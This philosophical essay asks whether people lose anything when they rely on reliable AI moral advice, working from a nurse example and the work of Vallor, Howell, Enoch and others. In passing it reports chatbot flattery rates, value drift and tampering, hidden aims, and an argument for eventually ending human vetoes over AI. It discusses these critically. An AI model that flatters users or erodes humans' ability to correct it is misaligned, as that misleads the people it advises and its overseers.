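# Does the loss of human moral skill matter if AI moral advice is reliable?

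## What moral deskilling is and what reliable advice would mean

Moral deskilling is the loss of moral skill through lack of practice, or the failure to acquire it. The idea comes from the sociology of work, where "deskilling" means the decline of a craft once a machine takes over the job. It now also applies to AI chatbots, because many people ask them what they ought to do. Philosophers disagree about whether people who come to depend on the chatbots' answers lose anything that matters if those answers are good.

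Suppose a hospital nurse suspects that a colleague is stealing painkillers meant for patients. She likes the colleague, isn't certain, and knows that a report could end the colleague's career. She asks a chatbot, which tells her to go to the ward manager that day and to stick to what she saw. Over the next ten years she asks the same chatbot about other problems, such as what to do when a family wants a diagnosis kept from the patient or a manager wants an incident report toned down. The advice is good every time, including the first, and she always follows it. Then one night a surgeon walks into the operating theatre looking unsteady. The patient is already under anaesthetic and there is no time to ask the chatbot, so the nurse has to judge alone.

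Whether she is ready depends on what she learned in those ten years, which the quality of the advice doesn't determine. She may have absorbed the reasons along with the verdicts, as an apprentice would, or read only the verdict at the end of each answer.

### Moral skill and its loss

That night she needs moral skill, the practised ability to notice what matters morally in a situation, weigh it, judge what to do and be moved to do it. Any of these parts can fail on its own. She might blame the surgeon's unsteadiness on a long shift and think no more about it. She might see the danger but give the surgeon's seniority too much weight. She might weigh everything sensibly and still reach no verdict, because for years she has taken her verdicts from outside sources. Or she might know that someone must stop the operation but keep quiet.

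A chatbot that answers typed questions mainly takes over the weighing and judging. The nurse still had to notice the moral question before she could ask it, and she still had to walk to the manager's office herself. Ten years of advice could therefore weaken her ability to weigh and judge much more than her ability to notice moral questions and act on the answers.

In *The Future of Military Virtue*, the philosopher Vallor (2013) borrowed the word "deskilling" from debates that go back to the sociologist Harry Braverman, who in 1974 described how automated machine tools devalued skilled machinists' knowledge. Vallor asked whether automated weapons might do something similar to soldiers' moral abilities. She generalized the idea in a 2015 paper, the one later writers usually cite. One of them, Green, applies the idea to AI that makes decisions on people's behalf in *Artificial Intelligence,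 Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling*, and compares the problem with that of airline pilots who rely on the autopilot.

Her argument starts from an old claim about virtue, which she takes from Aristotle. People are not born honest. They become honest by telling the truth many times over, at first with guidance from someone who already is, until they can see for themselves whom to tell, when, and how much. Moral skill is necessary for virtue on this account but does not guarantee it, since a person can know what to do and fail to do it dependably, or do it only for selfish reasons. If a machine makes the decisions, the practice goes, the skill does not form, and virtue has nothing to grow on. (Vallor counts the motive to act as part of virtue and leaves it out of the skill. For the question about AI advice it makes sense to include it, because a nurse who knows the answer and cannot bring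 herself to speak is no help to the patient.)

Whether a technology deskills people is, Vallor says, an empirical question that depends on how they use it. She points out that sociologists used the concept less once computers had freed many office workers from filing and copying for more demanding work. *Tools of war and virtue* (Hovd, 2023) lists what moral skills need on Vallor's account: models to learn from, basic motivation, mental and emotional resources, and enough occasions to practise. An automated weapon takes away the occasions to practise, and Vallor adds that it makes a poor model because it works too fast and too differently from a human mind. A chatbot is a less clear case, because it can also take away those occasions but sets out reasons in ordinary language that a person could learn from.

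Hovd also thinks that Vallor's account ties moral skill too closely to particular settings. He argues that it works only if military virtue is distinct from other virtue and soldiers can learn it only in war. His counterexample is one of Vallor's own heroes, Hugh Thompson, the American helicopter pilot who landed between fleeing villagers and advancing US troops during the My Lai massacre of 1968. Thompson grew up in a family that prized integrity and denounced the racism around it, and he was a boy scout and active in his church. Hovd finds it easy to imagine that someone with this background would have judged well without much experience of battle. He adds that if only war could teach the morality of war, it would be hard to justify civilian control of an army. He thinks the danger is more likely to lie in institutions, whose capacity to act well can change when their technology does.

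The objection is stronger against the military case than against the case of a general chatbot. Thompson brought to Vietnam a skill he had practised elsewhere, but a person who consults the same advisor about work, marriage, children and church may have nowhere else to practise it.

### Advice and deference

In taking the chatbot's advice, the nurse might be deferring to it or learning from its reasons. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagined a phone app that answers moral questions the way a map app gives directions, and asked why using it seems worse than using the map. He defined deference as forming and keeping a belief because someone else holds it. If the nurse reads the chatbot's reasons and comes to understand for herself why they support its answer, she has learned something and is not deferring, because her belief now rests on those reasons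 even though the advice prompted it.

Howell sorts moral deference by what the person hands over:

- **The facts.** Someone gives up meat because an expert on animals says that they can suffer. The conclusion is moral but the borrowed expertise is not. The nurse would be doing this if she asked how often missing doses turn out to be counting errors.
- **How one's own values apply.** A believer asks a priest whether to lie to parents who want to know if they were good parents. He already cares about honesty and about honouring his parents, and the priest works out which should prevail, acting as "a sort of moral calculator". In a murkier version he knows that the priest is using his values but has no idea which ones.
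- **The values themselves.** Someone goes to the priest to find out what is right, and comes away with a value that he did not hold before and that follows from none he did.

Howell calls these empirical, derivative and foundational deference, and finds each more troubling than the last. Deferring on facts seems unproblematic to him. He also accepts some deference of the other two kinds, since young children have to defer, a sociopath often should, and so should anyone in an emergency who has no better way to find out what is right. He thinks the problem lies mostly in the character of the person who needs to defer, and this argument from virtue applies even if the advisor is perfect.

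These distinctions also show which parts of moral skill go unused. A nurse who defers only on facts still weighs the considerations herself. If she asks the chatbot how her values apply, she hands over that weighing too, and if she takes her values from it, she no longer even decides what matters. Howell distinguishes all of this from acting on someone's word without forming a belief, as when he wears the shirt his wife recommends. That may be harmless with shirts, but a nurse who follows moral advice this way also misses the practice in moral judgment.

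People use chatbots in both ways. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who think through ethical dilemmas with the system. Several found that it helped them step back from their first emotional reaction, while others doubted that AI should have any part in shaping moral beliefs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, describes something closer to Howell's foundational kind. In one group of exchanges, some of them more than 200 turns long, users repeatedly asked whether they were doing the right thing, accepted the verdict, and often adopted the AI's prescriptions as their own standards without doing any moral reasoning themselves.

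It is hard to tell from the outside whether someone is learning from advice or deferring to it, because either way they end up agreeing with it. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett likewise distinguish being convinced by an AI's reasons, which can help a person grow morally, from deferring to it, which can prevent or even reverse that growth. In their first experiment, participants rated human advisors as more trustworthy than AI, but AI advice on everyday dilemmas persuaded them just as much.

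### Who asks

It is hard to tell how many people ask AI for moral advice, because most surveys ask about "personal" or "emotional" use, and both can include moral questions. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) offers one of the more direct counts. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In roughly 6% of those, or about 38,000, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health, careers, relationships and money made up 76% of this group. Ethics was a separate category outside the top four, which puts it below 1% of conversations overall. This surely understates how often people ask moral questions, because Anthropic filed each conversation under its most prominent topic. The nurse's question about her colleague, for example, could easily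 have been filed under careers.

Survey estimates are larger. Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, found that 27% of US adults used AI for emotional or social purposes in May 2026. The share was 36% among those aged 18 to 29, 38% among those aged 30 to 49, and 14% among those 65 and older. It was 30% among men and 24% among women. Of these users, 53% said they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people, or about one in seven US adults. About a quarter had used it to explore spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs. Newsday reported that nearly 60% found chatbots very or moderately helpful for personal decisions, while over a third said chatbots agreed with them too much.

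Survey results depend heavily on how the question is worded. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that only one in ten used chatbots for emotional support, but the 27% figure also includes entertainment and relationship advice. Among the 121 participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45% asked a chatbot about personal decisions or dilemmas at least a few times a week and 12% never did. These participants were already keen users of the technology, so their answers are weak evidence of what the public does.

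*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, by Zheng, Law and colleagues, asked explicitly about moral advice. It surveyed 695 Americans, in two samples from March and September 2025, on how often they sought such advice from a chatbot. Religious people sought it more often. The correlation with how religious respondents said they were was 0.21 in one sample and 0.27 in the other. The correlation with how often they prayed and attended services was 0.31 and 0.33, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation in how often people sought advice. The link remained after adjustment for age, education, income and politics.

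The most likely explanation is that religious participants sought moral advice more often from everybody, and that this habit accounted for most of the statistical link. A greater readiness to see chatbots as moral authorities accounted for a smaller part. Zheng and colleagues conclude that people consult AI in addition to their other advisers rather than replacing them. If so, that is mildly reassuring about deskilling, since someone who gets advice from a sister, a priest and a chatbot still has to choose between them. But each participant answered only once, so the surveys cannot show whether people stop consulting their other advisers over time.

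More people may trust AI's guidance than use it. According to Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026), one in three US adults, and 39% of Generation Z, consider AI's spiritual guidance as trustworthy as a pastor's.

### Four meanings of "reliable"

Reliable advice is advice that is right in a high share of cases. That leaves open which cases, and when.

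An advisor can be right on average and still do badly on one kind of question. Anthropic measured one way advice can go wrong, which is flattery. It looked at how often Claude agreed too readily with people who came for guidance or praised them too much. The rate was 9% overall, 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Relationships made up about an eighth of the guidance conversations but, on these figures, about a third of those with flattery. The rate was also higher when people pushed back against what Claude had told them (18%) than when they did not (9%). The overall rate is therefore a poor guide for someone who asks mostly about their marriage and often pushes back.

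Being right in unfamiliar cases is a further requirement, because a track record covers only questions that people have already asked. The nurse's chatbot might have an excellent record on thefts and falsified reports but go badly wrong when she asks whether to override a diagnostic system that no one on the ward understands.

AI advice that is right this year may not be right next year. In Anthropic's tests, one version of Claude, Opus 4.7, flattered people about their relationships half as often as the version before it. That was an improvement, but it also means that the same question could get a different answer after an update that the person asking had no say in. Value drift is an unintended change in what an AI system treats as good or right, whether through training, updates or use. Anthropic warns in *Claude's Constitution*, the document that sets out the values it wants Claude to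 have, that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour may not always match those ideals.

Last, advice can be right until someone tampers with the advisor. Suppose the hospital's supplier quietly retrains the nurse's chatbot to discourage reports that would cost the hospital money. This is value corruption, a deliberate change for the worse. It may not show in the chatbot's average accuracy if its advice stays sound on every question except the few the supplier cares about.

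The dispute over moral deskilling changes with the meaning chosen. If the chatbot is right only on average, a nurse without moral skill will sometimes follow bad advice with no means of spotting it, and hardly anyone would call her loss harmless. If it is right in all four ways and always within reach, she will never need to catch it out, and those who still regret her loss have to say that the skill is good for something besides preventing errors. Vallor argues on something like these terms. She grants, for the sake of argument, machines that make far fewer errors than the best-trained soldiers, and still thinks that the loss of human skill has a price. The harder situation is the one in between, where the advisor has a fine record and nobody can promise that it will last. (None of the four meanings covers whether the advisor is available at all, which was the nurse's trouble in the operating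 theatre.)

An independent check matters a good deal in that middle ground. A check is independent if its errors have different causes from those of the system it tests. Suppose an advisor is wrong in 5 cases out of 100, and a checker misses one error in ten, whatever its cause. On average, one uncaught error remains in every 200 cases. If the checker has the same blind spots as the advisor, it misses all 5 errors in every 100 cases. A second AI trained on the same data may share those blind spots, and so may a person who has taken her values from the advisor for ten years.

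Humans can correct an AI if they can find out that its values or conduct have gone wrong and can then stop, retrain or replace it without the system preventing them. The ability to shut it down is of little use if they can't tell when they should.

There are three competing views on whether moral deskilling matters if AI moral advice is reliable. The harmlessness view is that deskilling does no more harm than forgetting long division did after the calculator. The intrinsic-worth view is that moral skill is worth having for its own sake, however good the advice. The reserve view is that people should keep their moral skill because they may need it to detect and correct an AI whose values have gone wrong.

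## The case that losing moral skill would be harmless

Many adults who learned long division at school would struggle to do it on paper today, and hardly any of them feel the poorer for it. On the harmlessness view, moral skill could go the same way once AI advice is good enough. The argument has five steps:

1. If people use a skill only to reach right answers, the skill is worth no more than the right answers it brings them.
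2. People use moral skill only to reach right answers about what to do.
3. An artificial moral advisor (any AI system that people consult about right and wrong) reaches those answers more often than they would unaided.
4. The advisor is available whenever they need an answer.
5. So people who lose their moral skill lose nothing, for as long as the advisor stays that good and stays available.

Defenders of the harmlessness view have to assume that the AI advisor is right more often than people are, and also that people mostly can't tell when they are more likely to be right than it is. A nurse who is a worse judge than her chatbot overall might still catch some of its mistakes. Suppose that on 100 yes-or-no questions the chatbot is wrong 5 times and the nurse, judging alone, is wrong 19 times. They disagree on 20 questions, and she is right on 3 of those. If she always follows the chatbot,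 she makes 5 mistakes, and if she always follows her own judgment, she makes 19. Her skill improves on the chatbot only if she can pick out disagreements in which she is more likely than not to be right. If she could pick out exactly those 3, she would make only 2 mistakes.

The argument also fits some parts of moral skill better than others. An advisor can plausibly replace weighing and judging, but a nurse who no longer notices moral questions won't ask the advisor about them. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) describes one proposed remedy, an AI that would constantly monitor a person's body, mental state and surroundings, warn her of likely bias and suggest the best course of action. The nurse would then not have to notice moral questions herself, though she would still have to act on the advice.

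### The calculator analogy

A shopkeeper adding up a bill wants the right total. A calculator finds it faster and with fewer mistakes than she would, and every phone has one. The customer pays the same amount whether or not the shopkeeper understands the sum. Keeping up her arithmetic would take hours she could spend on parts of the business that no device can do for her.

The mathematician Alfred North Whitehead made the general argument in 1911 that civilization advances as people become able to do more things without thinking about them. He compared thinking to a cavalry charge, which an army can make only a few times in a battle and should save for the decisive moments. Danaher (2018) discusses the passage in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*.

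The nurse's patients need their painkillers, and the colleague she suspects needs a fair hearing. It makes no difference to any of them whether she worked out what to do herself or followed an AI's advice. Erler and Müller note that a calculator helps people get the right result without improving their mathematical abilities. A moral advisor might likewise lead people to act better without making them better judges, and on the harmlessness view that is enough.

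In *The calculator analogy* (2026), Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues asked how well the comparison fits language models, the systems behind chatbots. They write about students, but their analysis also applies to moral advice. They divide a task into three stages: framing the problem, working it through, and interpreting the result. A calculator does only the second. When friends split a restaurant bill, it can divide one number by another, but it can't work out which number is the total or why they should divide at all. A language model can do all three stages. For the nurse, it can frame the missing painkillers as a question of patient safety more than of loyalty, weigh the considerations, and draft her report to the manager.

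Voinea and colleagues find two further differences between calculators and language models. People still have to interpret the number a calculator gives them, but a language model's answer reads like a finished piece of thinking, which tempts them to stop there. A calculator also gives the right output whenever the input is right, while a language model can give a fluent, misleading answer even to a well-framed question, so its users have more to check. They conclude that the analogy is not exactly wrong but leaves out too much.

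A defender of the harmlessness view can accept most of this. If chatbots take over whole chains of reasoning, and do it so smoothly that people stop thinking, then people may lose more skill to them than they ever lost to calculators. It doesn't follow that the loss would hurt anyone. The cost of checking is more of a problem, because the argument depends on the advisor's being right and nobody can check moral advice the way they can check a sum. (Calculators are also an odd precedent for a harmless loss, since the studies that Voinea and colleagues review found no general loss of mathematical skill.)

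Danaher is wary of historical comparisons like this one. People who worry about AI often hear that Socrates, in Plato's *Phaedrus*, worried that writing would weaken memory. Danaher points out that Socrates looks wrong only because everyone now knows what writing made possible, and that nobody has that hindsight about AI. The comparison with the calculator also depends on hindsight.

### When losing a skill does no harm

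Danaher grants that people probably do get worse at tasks they hand over to machines, but he argues, without relying on history, that this isn't always bad. He was answering the writer Nicholas Carr, who argued in *The Glass Cage* (2014) that automation weakens the mind and so leaves people less able to think the important thoughts that Whitehead wanted to free them for. Danaher gives the example of his bank, which began to sort his spending automatically and suggest savings. He had always found this job mind-numbing and failed at it. He now saves more money each month, though he no longer keeps track in his head.

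Danaher says that to turn such cases into a general objection, Carr would have to show that the decline spreads well beyond the task, or that it destroys an ability so valuable in itself that life would be much worse without it. People who value a mental task only for its results can hand it over and lose nothing, unless something cuts them off from their tools. How much they should prepare for that depends on how likely it is and how bad it would be. Danaher thinks total disconnection is rare enough that staying in practice may be wasted effort.

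That seems right about household budgets but less clearly right about moral judgment, because the stakes are sometimes highest when there is no time to ask for advice, as with the unsteady surgeon. An advisor that monitored the nurse's surroundings would partly solve this problem, if hospitals allowed one in an operating theatre.

Danaher sets moral decisions aside in this paper, though he thinks some of his points about degeneration are relevant to them. His rule of thumb is to avoid AI help when a task is worth doing for its own sake, the loss of ability would be widespread and the practical benefits are slight. Moral judgment comes into nearly every part of life, so the loss would be widespread. But if the advice is reliable, the benefits are substantial, and the rule gives no reason to avoid it, even for someone who thinks moral judgment is worth exercising for its own sake. Danaher also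 cites research suggesting that people who are short of money or time think less well about everything else, and he expects AI to relieve them of some of that load. A nurse at the end of a double shift probably judges moral questions less well too.

### Other people bear the risk

Danaher's budgeting software mostly affects Danaher. Moral decisions affect other people, and several philosophers think that this strengthens the case for deference.

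Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman fear in *AI and Phronesis* that AI will erode practical wisdom, but they also raise what they call a powerful objection to their own view. Human judges and hiring managers have treated many people unfairly. If algorithms would treat those people better, why should anyone worry more about preserving the judge's skill than about them? Perhaps the virtuous response to the faults of human judgment is to gradually hand these decisions over to algorithms. Eisikovits and Feldman reply largely that people don't value outcomes alone, which a defendant whose sentence was ten years too long might find hard to accept.

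In *Moral Deference*, David Enoch similarly argues that people have a duty to minimize their risk of acting wrongly, all else being equal. If someone else is more likely to know what is right, deferring to that person is sometimes morally required and can even be admirable. A nurse who insists on working everything out for herself is taking chances with her patients' safety. Knutzen, who partly disagrees with Enoch, finds this compelling and says in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency* that refusing to defer can amount to "unjustified recklessness".

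Enoch agrees that moral deference seems fishy. He traces the unease to the emotions that go with moral judgment, which are about particular things, such as a patient in pain, rather than "whatever is right" in the abstract. Someone who acts on another person's word may know that an act is right without responding to what makes it right. Enoch thinks this explains the discomfort but doesn't remove the duty to defer.

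Knutzen reads Enoch as making deference more or less mandatory whenever people reasonably believe it will make their moral beliefs more accurate. With a good enough chatbot, that might be almost every time they have a moral question. Knutzen objects that the convincing examples are one-off cases, and that deferring for years is different. Suppose a friend tells someone that it would be wrong to hunt arctic foxes to extinction. If the friend's word is still that person's only reason for believing it twenty years later, that is disappointing in a way that relying on the friend's word about how foxes mate would not be.

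Enoch's duty, however, applies again with each new question, and deferring may strengthen it. Each time the nurse defers, she gets less practice, her judgment becomes less reliable, and she has more reason to defer next time. The duty would give her a reason to stay in practice only if practice now would prevent wrongs later, when the advisor is unavailable or mistaken.

Sreenivasan (2015), in *A Plea for Moral Deference*, denies that there is anything suspect about deferring to others on moral questions. He imagines that a poor cousin is coming to town for a job interview and needs somewhere to stay. Sreenivasan's flat is tiny, and he has a baby at home. He could put the cousin on the floor, pay for a modest hotel or ask a friend with more room, and he has no idea whether generosity requires him to pay for the hotel. Gina, whom he knows to be a model of generosity, says that it doesn't.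 She advises him to offer the friend's couch, and his own floor as well so that the cousin doesn't feel unwanted, and to let the cousin choose. Sreenivasan can't see why this is right but believes her because she is reliably right.

Sreenivasan admits that a person who defers to moral advice is missing something valuable, an understanding of why the advice is right. But suppose this person can't understand it, however hard he tries. Then he can only defer, guess or do nothing. None of these would bring him understanding, so its value gives him no reason not to defer. Now suppose he could work out the answer and ought to. Then his fault is not working it out, and he would be just as much at fault if he guessed. Sreenivasan concludes that in both cases there is nothing wrong with the deference itself.

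This is a good defence of someone who defers today, but it defends deskilling less well, because Sreenivasan takes as given what a person can understand, and ten years of deference may change that. He agrees that it is better not to have to defer, if only because self-reliant people still have answers when no good advisor is around. His example also requires more skill from the person deferring than it seems to. Gina is an expert on generosity, which is easier than being an expert on what is right all things considered, and Sreenivasan says that people can fill the gap with their own judgment. Someone whose judgment had faded would need an advisor that was reliable about the whole decision.

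### Handing over the largest decisions

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that people should defer to a superintelligence, a machine far better than any human at almost every kind of thinking, whenever they feasibly can, because its beliefs would probably be truer than theirs on most topics. He called this the principle of epistemic deference, and the EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* describes it as a rule of thumb. Bostrom was writing about how to choose a superintelligence's values. Since people may not know what they truly want or what is morally right, they could leave some of the work of finding out to the machine instead of guessing.

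The principle is about the machine's knowledge, which doesn't guarantee that its goals are good. Bostrom warns in the same book that a superintelligence need not have the benevolence, humility or other values that people associate with wisdom. An advisor could therefore know what the nurse should do and advise her to do something else.

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, which the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) wrote as a visiting scholar at the research group Forethought, makes the fullest current case for handing moral decisions to AI. It concerns society's highest-stakes decisions, such as how to use the resources of space and how to treat digital minds, if there are any. Bentham's Bulldog thinks AIs should eventually make most of these decisions because they could be more virtuous than people, far more intelligent, and quick enough to cope with very rapid technological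 change. Designers can build AIs with moral aims, whereas evolution shaped human character with no regard for morality. Bentham's Bulldog also argues that nearly every past society routinely practised some form of oppression, so it would be suspicious if ours made no such error.

Bentham's Bulldog adds that today's AIs are already nicer and more reflective than people, mostly because they give more reasonable answers to high-stakes questions than most people would. Anthropic's own figures on how often Claude flatters people are some reason to doubt this.

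Bentham's Bulldog favours letting people consult AI and keep the final say, but only for a transitional period. A human and a chess engine together could once beat a stronger engine. But once AIs are clearly better than people at moral judgment, a human veto would be like a beginner's veto over the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. People would also tend to reject the advice they most needed. If AIs reported that the suffering of wild animals was a moral emergency, most people would probably ignore it, just as people who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it. This argument goes further than the view that losing moral skill would be harmless, because it implies that human moral judgment does damage when it can overrule a better judge.

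Bentham's Bulldog does not want a handoff yet, and sets six conditions for one. Most of them require somebody to make a moral judgment about the AIs:

| Condition | What should come first | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Strong evidence that AIs have no hidden aims, from how they act when they could misbehave or from study of their inner workings | Which behaviour counts as bad, and whether good behaviour is sincere |
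| Philosophical aptitude | A genuine interest in moral truth, some views that people don't hold, and a willingness to revise them | Whether the AIs reason about morality better than the best philosophers |
| No lock-in | Values that keep changing in response to new evidence | Whether a change is an improvement |
| Coherence | Fairly stable preferences that change only for good reasons | Whether the reasons are good |
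| Intelligence | Enough ability for the decisions in question, and immense superiority before AIs make most of them | Mainly performance, and little that is moral |
| Testing | Good low-stakes decisions, for example in running a company, then a period of high-stakes decisions made mostly in consultation with AI | Whether the decisions were good |

Bentham's Bulldog suggests testing philosophical aptitude by surveying professional philosophers and designing benchmarks. Erler and Müller suggest that a pool of moral experts could help certify moral advisors. Both proposals require examiners who have moral skill of their own.

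The condition against lock-in is especially awkward because it calls for AIs whose values change, and someone has to tell whether a change is moral progress or value drift. Bentham's Bulldog proposes asking the AI whether what it has come to value is objectively good, once people are confident enough in its philosophical ability. Whether this works depends almost entirely on how well they have tested that ability.

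A defender could reply that this requires moral skill only once, and only in a few examiners, so everyone else could safely lose theirs. But Bentham's Bulldog also thinks an early handoff should ideally be reversible, through a legal process that would let humans take back control. Someone would then need enough moral judgment, perhaps decades later, to recognize when to use that process.

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued about handing decisions over to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Proponents compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, if at all. The argument resembles the calculator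 analogy, except that lives are at stake. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also defended human agency.

Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. Amodei said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished letting it govern society from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by Mills's article, which it had published.

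Moral advice doesn't fit neatly on either side of Amodei's distinction. A chatbot that tells the nurse what she ought to do isn't governing her, but it is doing more than carrying out a task she has set, because she is asking it what her aims should be. Mills also reports Amodei's view that people will often want to keep control of a decision even when an AI would make it better. Anyone who accepts this for moral questions rejects the idea that only right answers matter.

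### What the argument depends on

The harmlessness view stands or falls with four claims:

- Moral skill is good only for reaching right answers. If it is also worth having for its own sake, even a perfect advisor would not make up for its loss.
- People can know that the advisor is right more often than they are. Sreenivasan could trust Gina because he already knew that she was a good judge of generosity.
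- The advisor will stay right after updates, in new kinds of case and under tampering, or something other than ordinary people's moral skill will reveal that it hasn't.
- The occasions when people have to judge without the advisor are too rare or too minor to justify keeping in practice.

It is also not yet known whether people who rely on AI advice lose moral skill, and if they don't, the question of harm doesn't arise.

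## The case that moral skill matters even beside a perfect advisor

Suppose the nurse's chatbot is never wrong, no update or tampering will change this, and she can consult it at any moment, even in the operating theatre. Her lack of moral skill will then harm no patient. Defenders of the intrinsic-worth view think losing the skill would still matter. Some say she would be a lesser person or have a poorer life, and others say she would fail the people she makes decisions about.

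### What a borrowed belief leaves out

Howell assumes that moral truths exist and that his imaginary app, Google Morals, reports them correctly, but he still finds something wrong with getting moral beliefs from it.

He doesn't think fear of being misled explains this. Suppose a man with amnesia discovers that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie. He should probably believe it again. If he discovers that he used to believe abortion was wrong, it seems odd for him to readopt that belief on the same basis, even though his former self had no motive to deceive him.

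Howell's explanation is about character. On the roughly Aristotelian account he takes from the philosopher Julia Annas, a generous person reliably gives when she should, is glad to do it, and has beliefs about giving that fit with her feelings and motives. Google Morals supplies only the belief. Howell compares this to hearing from an expert that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera, believing it, and still being bored by the performance. Someone could learn from the app that he ought to give away much of his money and feel no inclination to do it, or do it and resent it.

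A moral belief taken from an advisor can reveal an existing fault, since a person who has to look up whether suffering is bad presumably doesn't feel much about suffering. It can also bypass a virtue the person has. If a nurse sits with a dying patient only because a chatbot told her to, her compassion plays no part, however compassionate she is. Howell also expects that, over time, a person may come to hold conflicting principles without noticing, because a belief unconnected to her other beliefs can't correct them.

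Two of Howell's invented characters show how much weight he puts on feeling. Urkel is an expert in ethical theory who has no moral intuitions. He asks the app whether causing needless pain is bad, and can use such answers to work out and defend a verdict on almost anything. Ursula can't follow a sophisticated moral argument and leaves the theory to others, but she reliably does the right thing and feels as she should about it. Howell admires Ursula and thinks Urkel seriously deficient, although Urkel is much better at giving reasons.

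The best reply comes from another of his characters, Gary, who wants to do right but doesn't trust his own intuitions. He fears that studying ethics would only give him sophisticated but wrong views, so he asks the app every time and does what it says. If someone objects that working out right and wrong is every moral agent's job, Gary answers that he never agreed to take that job and now quits. Everyone has a body to look after too, and nobody minds when people ask a doctor how to do it.

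Howell agrees that Gary has an important virtue, because Gary cares about having the right moral beliefs and is good at getting them. When other people bear the risk, as in Enoch's defence of deference, this may be the virtue they would most want him to have. But Howell objects that it is the only virtue Gary acts from. Gary tells his sister the truth and treats his father patiently out of the same general conscientiousness, not out of honesty or patience.

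That is a shortcoming in a brother or a son, but less obviously one in a nurse, whose patients might well choose Gary over someone warmer who makes more mistakes. Howell's conclusion allows for this. He claims only that a person who has to defer is, other things equal, not as good as one who doesn't, and he doesn't say that people should defer less often. If Gary visits his father every week because the app says he should, he may also come to enjoy the visits and see for himself why they matter. By Howell's definition, he would then no longer be deferring.

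### Knowing that an act is wrong and understanding why

Alison Hills, whose 2009 paper on moral testimony Howell discusses, thinks deference leaves out moral understanding. On her account, someone who understands why an act is wrong has six abilities. They can follow another person's explanation and give one in their own words. They can also draw the conclusion when given the reason, and supply the reason when given the conclusion. Finally, they can do these last two things in a case that is similar but not identical.

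Suppose a family asks a nurse to hide a cancer diagnosis from their father, who keeps asking what is wrong with him. A chatbot tells her that this would be wrong, and she believes it. It would be wrong because he wants to know and has decisions to make about his treatment and the time he has left. A week later, a different patient tells her that he doesn't want to hear his results and would like his wife to deal with everything. If the nurse took only the verdict from the first case, she may conclude that she has to tell this patient too, since he also doesn't know his diagnosis. If she had understood why hiding the diagnosis was wrong, she would see that respect for the patient's wishes now counts against telling him.

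The reason can also apply where the cases look nothing alike. A surgeon asks a patient to consent to an operation and doesn't mention a drug treatment that might work just as well. The nurse sees no connection with the father's case because nobody is hiding a diagnosis, but the surgeon is also withholding information the patient needs to decide.

With a perfect advisor, none of this has to lead to a mistake, because she can ask about each new case, though in the surgeon's case the advisor would have to prompt her. One of the usual reasons for valuing understanding is that it makes people act well more reliably, and that reason no longer applies. But she still can't explain her actions. When the father's daughter asks why she won't keep the secret, she can only say that the chatbot advised against it. Howell thinks that people expect more from one another, and that it is hard to trust someone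 whose praise and blame follow no pattern she can explain.

A defender of AI advice can reply that a perfect advisor could teach its user the reasons as well as the verdicts. Howell's own criticism of Hills supports this reply. He doubts that understanding why an act is wrong differs much from knowing why it is wrong, and people can pass on such knowledge, as parents do to their children. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, likewise argue that moral advice can improve people under the right conditions.

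This is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI advice must destroy understanding, but it doesn't support the harmlessness view. A nurse who has learned the reasons well enough to handle the next case alone has kept her moral skill, or gained some. The dispute is about a nurse who hasn't kept her skill, and the reply gives no reason to think she has lost nothing. Urkel's case also suggests a limit to what an advisor can teach, because he has all the explanations anyone could want and still doesn't care.

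### Judging as part of a good life

For Eisikovits and Feldman, the nurse would lose part of what makes a human life go well. They start from Aristotle's argument that a thing does well when it performs its characteristic activity well, as a knife does when it cuts well. For human beings, that activity is reasoning, which includes deciding what to do. So people live well partly by exercising practical wisdom, the ability to give each detail of a situation its proper weight. Eisikovits and Feldman accept that an AI might imitate this ability, but they worry that if judges do less judging and personnel managers do less hiring, we would "become less of ourselves".

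On this view, advice can't replace judgment any more than a perfect recording can replace playing the piano. The recording may sound better, but a pianist who gives up playing because of it loses something she valued apart from the sound. Eisikovits and Feldman add that judgment needs practice, so removing some occasions for it may weaken it everywhere else. That claim is empirical, and their point about the good life doesn't depend on it.

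However, a judge's mistakes can send people to prison, unlike a pianist's, and the objection that Eisikovits and Feldman raise against their own argument applies here. If an AI would sentence people more fairly, what happens to those people matters more than the judge's flourishing. Eisikovits and Feldman's argument therefore gives only weak support for letting fallible people decide about others.

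The argument is stronger as a reason to keep the skill. The judge could work out a sentence before looking at the AI's, or practise on old cases, and no defendant would be worse off. Many moral questions mostly concern the person who asks them, such as whether to forgive a parent who has died, or how much of a life to give to work. In these cases the person who judges badly suffers most of the harm, so the objection is much weaker.

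Someone who finds moral decisions agonizing might still ask why she should count making them as part of a good life. An Aristotelian has to say that she is missing out whether or not she minds, as someone who has never had or wanted a friend might be. People who think a good life consists of what a person enjoys or wants will reject this, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle the disagreement.

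### Mudd on the output standard

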